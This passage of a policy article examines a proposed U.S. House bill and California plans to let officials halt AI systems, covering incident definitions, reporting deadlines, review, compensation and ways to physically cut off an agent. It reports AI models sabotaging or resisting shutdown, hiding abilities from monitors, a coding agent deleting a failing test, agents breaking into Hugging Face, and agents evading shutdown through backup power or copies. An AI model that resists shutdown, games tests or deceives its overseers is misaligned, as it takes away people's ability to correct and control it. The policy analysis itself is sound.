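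The House bill puts some limit on the breadth of a mistaken halt by requiring an order to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a service or moving its users to an earlier version.

### What counts as an incident?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, four kinds of event count as covered incidents if they happen outside structured testing. One is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three have no measurable threshold. They are interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an ability or action from a monitor, and loss of control, which includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

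Fairly trivial events could meet these definitions. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is pursuing an unintended goal. Perez describes experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. The secretary would not have to act on every such event, but a definition that covers ordinary misbehaviour does little to restrain whoever orders a halt.

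In other cases the definition may be too narrow. The secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so if the only concern is deaths or damage, the secretary cannot issue the order until the harm is done.

The exemption for testing is also awkward, because OpenAI's agents were under test when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied. The government could have replied that testing has to take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill's definition of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) includes that condition, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

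Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would shut down and when that would be justified. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, Bureau of AI makes a similar criticism of the state and federal proposals. The criticism applies more to California's recommendations than to the House bill, which names an official, lists the possible actions and defines an incident. The bill's larger gap is that it sets no standard of proof, so a court would have to decide whether one credible report is enough.

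Officials also need to hear about an incident in time. The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In July, according to Perez, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. If a company took that long under the bill, the government might not hear of an incident until 19 days after the victim had stopped it. California's plan would cut the deadline for most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Earlier reports will contain more mistakes, so a state that acts on them will order more false halts unless it checks them first.

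Even a report made promptly may mislead, because AI models have concealed their abilities and deceived their overseers in experiments. Perez therefore wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the underlying evidence.

### Acting before a court does

Under the House bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no decision by then, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

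The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order and no expiry date, so an order works like a latching trip. A mistaken order could last a week without anyone in government reviewing it. If the company finds proof of a false alarm on the third day, it is too late to petition the secretary and the company has to go to court.

Supporters of the bill stress that the power has to exist before a crisis. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, one supporter points out that no law guarantees companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Another expects developers who can stop their agents to release products faster and win customers. The main argument for acting before a court rules is speed, because an agent can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments.

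The cost rule described earlier supports this up to a point. Suppose a dangerous agent would do $50 million of damage a day and stopping it costs $5 million a day. Stopping it is then the better choice if the chance of real danger is above 10%. A longer court review doesn't change that threshold, because both losses grow with each day of delay, but it raises the cost of a wrongful halt from $5 million for a one-day review to $100 million for a 20-day review. Urgency can therefore justify an immediate order, but it is also a reason to require a quick review.

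Older laws divide the power to order a halt in several ways. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 by emergency order, without going to court first, and let it fly again in November 2020 after changes to its flight-control software. American workplace inspectors who find an imminent danger have to ask a federal court to stop the work, and the court can let some staff stay to shut the process down safely. On British trains, passengers have long been able to raise the alarm, and the Regulation of Railways Act 1868 set a fine of up to £5 for doing so without good cause.

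According to Perez, the law can let everyone stop a machine when the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe, as with an escalator. An AI agent often meets neither condition, which is a reason to let only a few authorised people stop it and to verify their orders. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A fine for misuse would not deter such a stranger if nobody could identify him.

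### Who pays for a mistake?

The House bill does not compensate a company or its customers if an order turns out to be wrong. American law also generally shields the federal government from damages claims over discretionary decisions. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but would face no penalty for a needless halt, has a reason to order too many halts.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company at the bill's minimum of $500 million a year earns about $1.4 million a day from the AI it sells, so the maximum fine would be about 15 times what it could gain by carrying on. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more than the fine each day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The attorney general could then sue for a court order.

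Developers face a similar imbalance when deciding on their own halts. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had endangered the public by lacking proper safeguards and monitoring. If courts make developers pay for missed trips while customers bear the losses from false ones, developers will lower their trip points and stop more harmless work. That may be right where the danger is great, but the people who lose service have little say in that decision.

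Lawmakers could make the government compensate companies for mistaken halt orders. Officials would then have to weigh the cost of a false halt, though they might also hesitate in a real emergency. Compensation would be fairer if it depended on the evidence available at the time, since an order can be reasonable and still prove unnecessary. The House bill would make this easier to judge by requiring the company to preserve the model and its activity records after an order.

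A cheaper reform would let each order lapse after, say, seven days unless the government shows a judge why it should continue. This would limit the loss from a mistake, but a dangerous system could restart if officials missed the deadline. A judge could reduce that risk by granting a short extension while reviewing the evidence. Perez's proposed duty to maintain a minimum of essential services would limit the harm to the public in either case.

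### Why officials cannot simply cut the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off the electricity if a company refused an order or lost control of its system. The report ranks this last of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. The other five, in order, are monitoring, revoking the AI's credentials, having the developer shut down the model, having the data centre's operator shut down the site, and forcing network companies to disconnect it.

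Each of these methods can fail. An agent may hold accounts that nobody knows about, or copies of it may be running on computers the developer does not control. The data centre's operator may be unwilling to act or impossible to reach. A court order could compel an unwilling operator but would take time, and blocking the network means reaching many private companies and closing every route.

Cutting grid power may not stop the computers either. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on on-site backup power. Companies install backup power to keep grid faults from interrupting harmless work, but it would keep a dangerous agent running equally well. With 48 hours of fuel, for example, the agent would have two more days to work or copy itself elsewhere. Officials would therefore also need someone to switch off the generators, and anyone able to do that could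 probably have shut down the computers directly.

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer has no way to stop the adapted agent.

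The House bill might not cover that firm, since it applies only to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology. The secretary could change that definition by rule. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Finding the system may be the hardest part. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be running at any of many small sites. Shutting down the wrong site would cut off its customers and leave the agent running.
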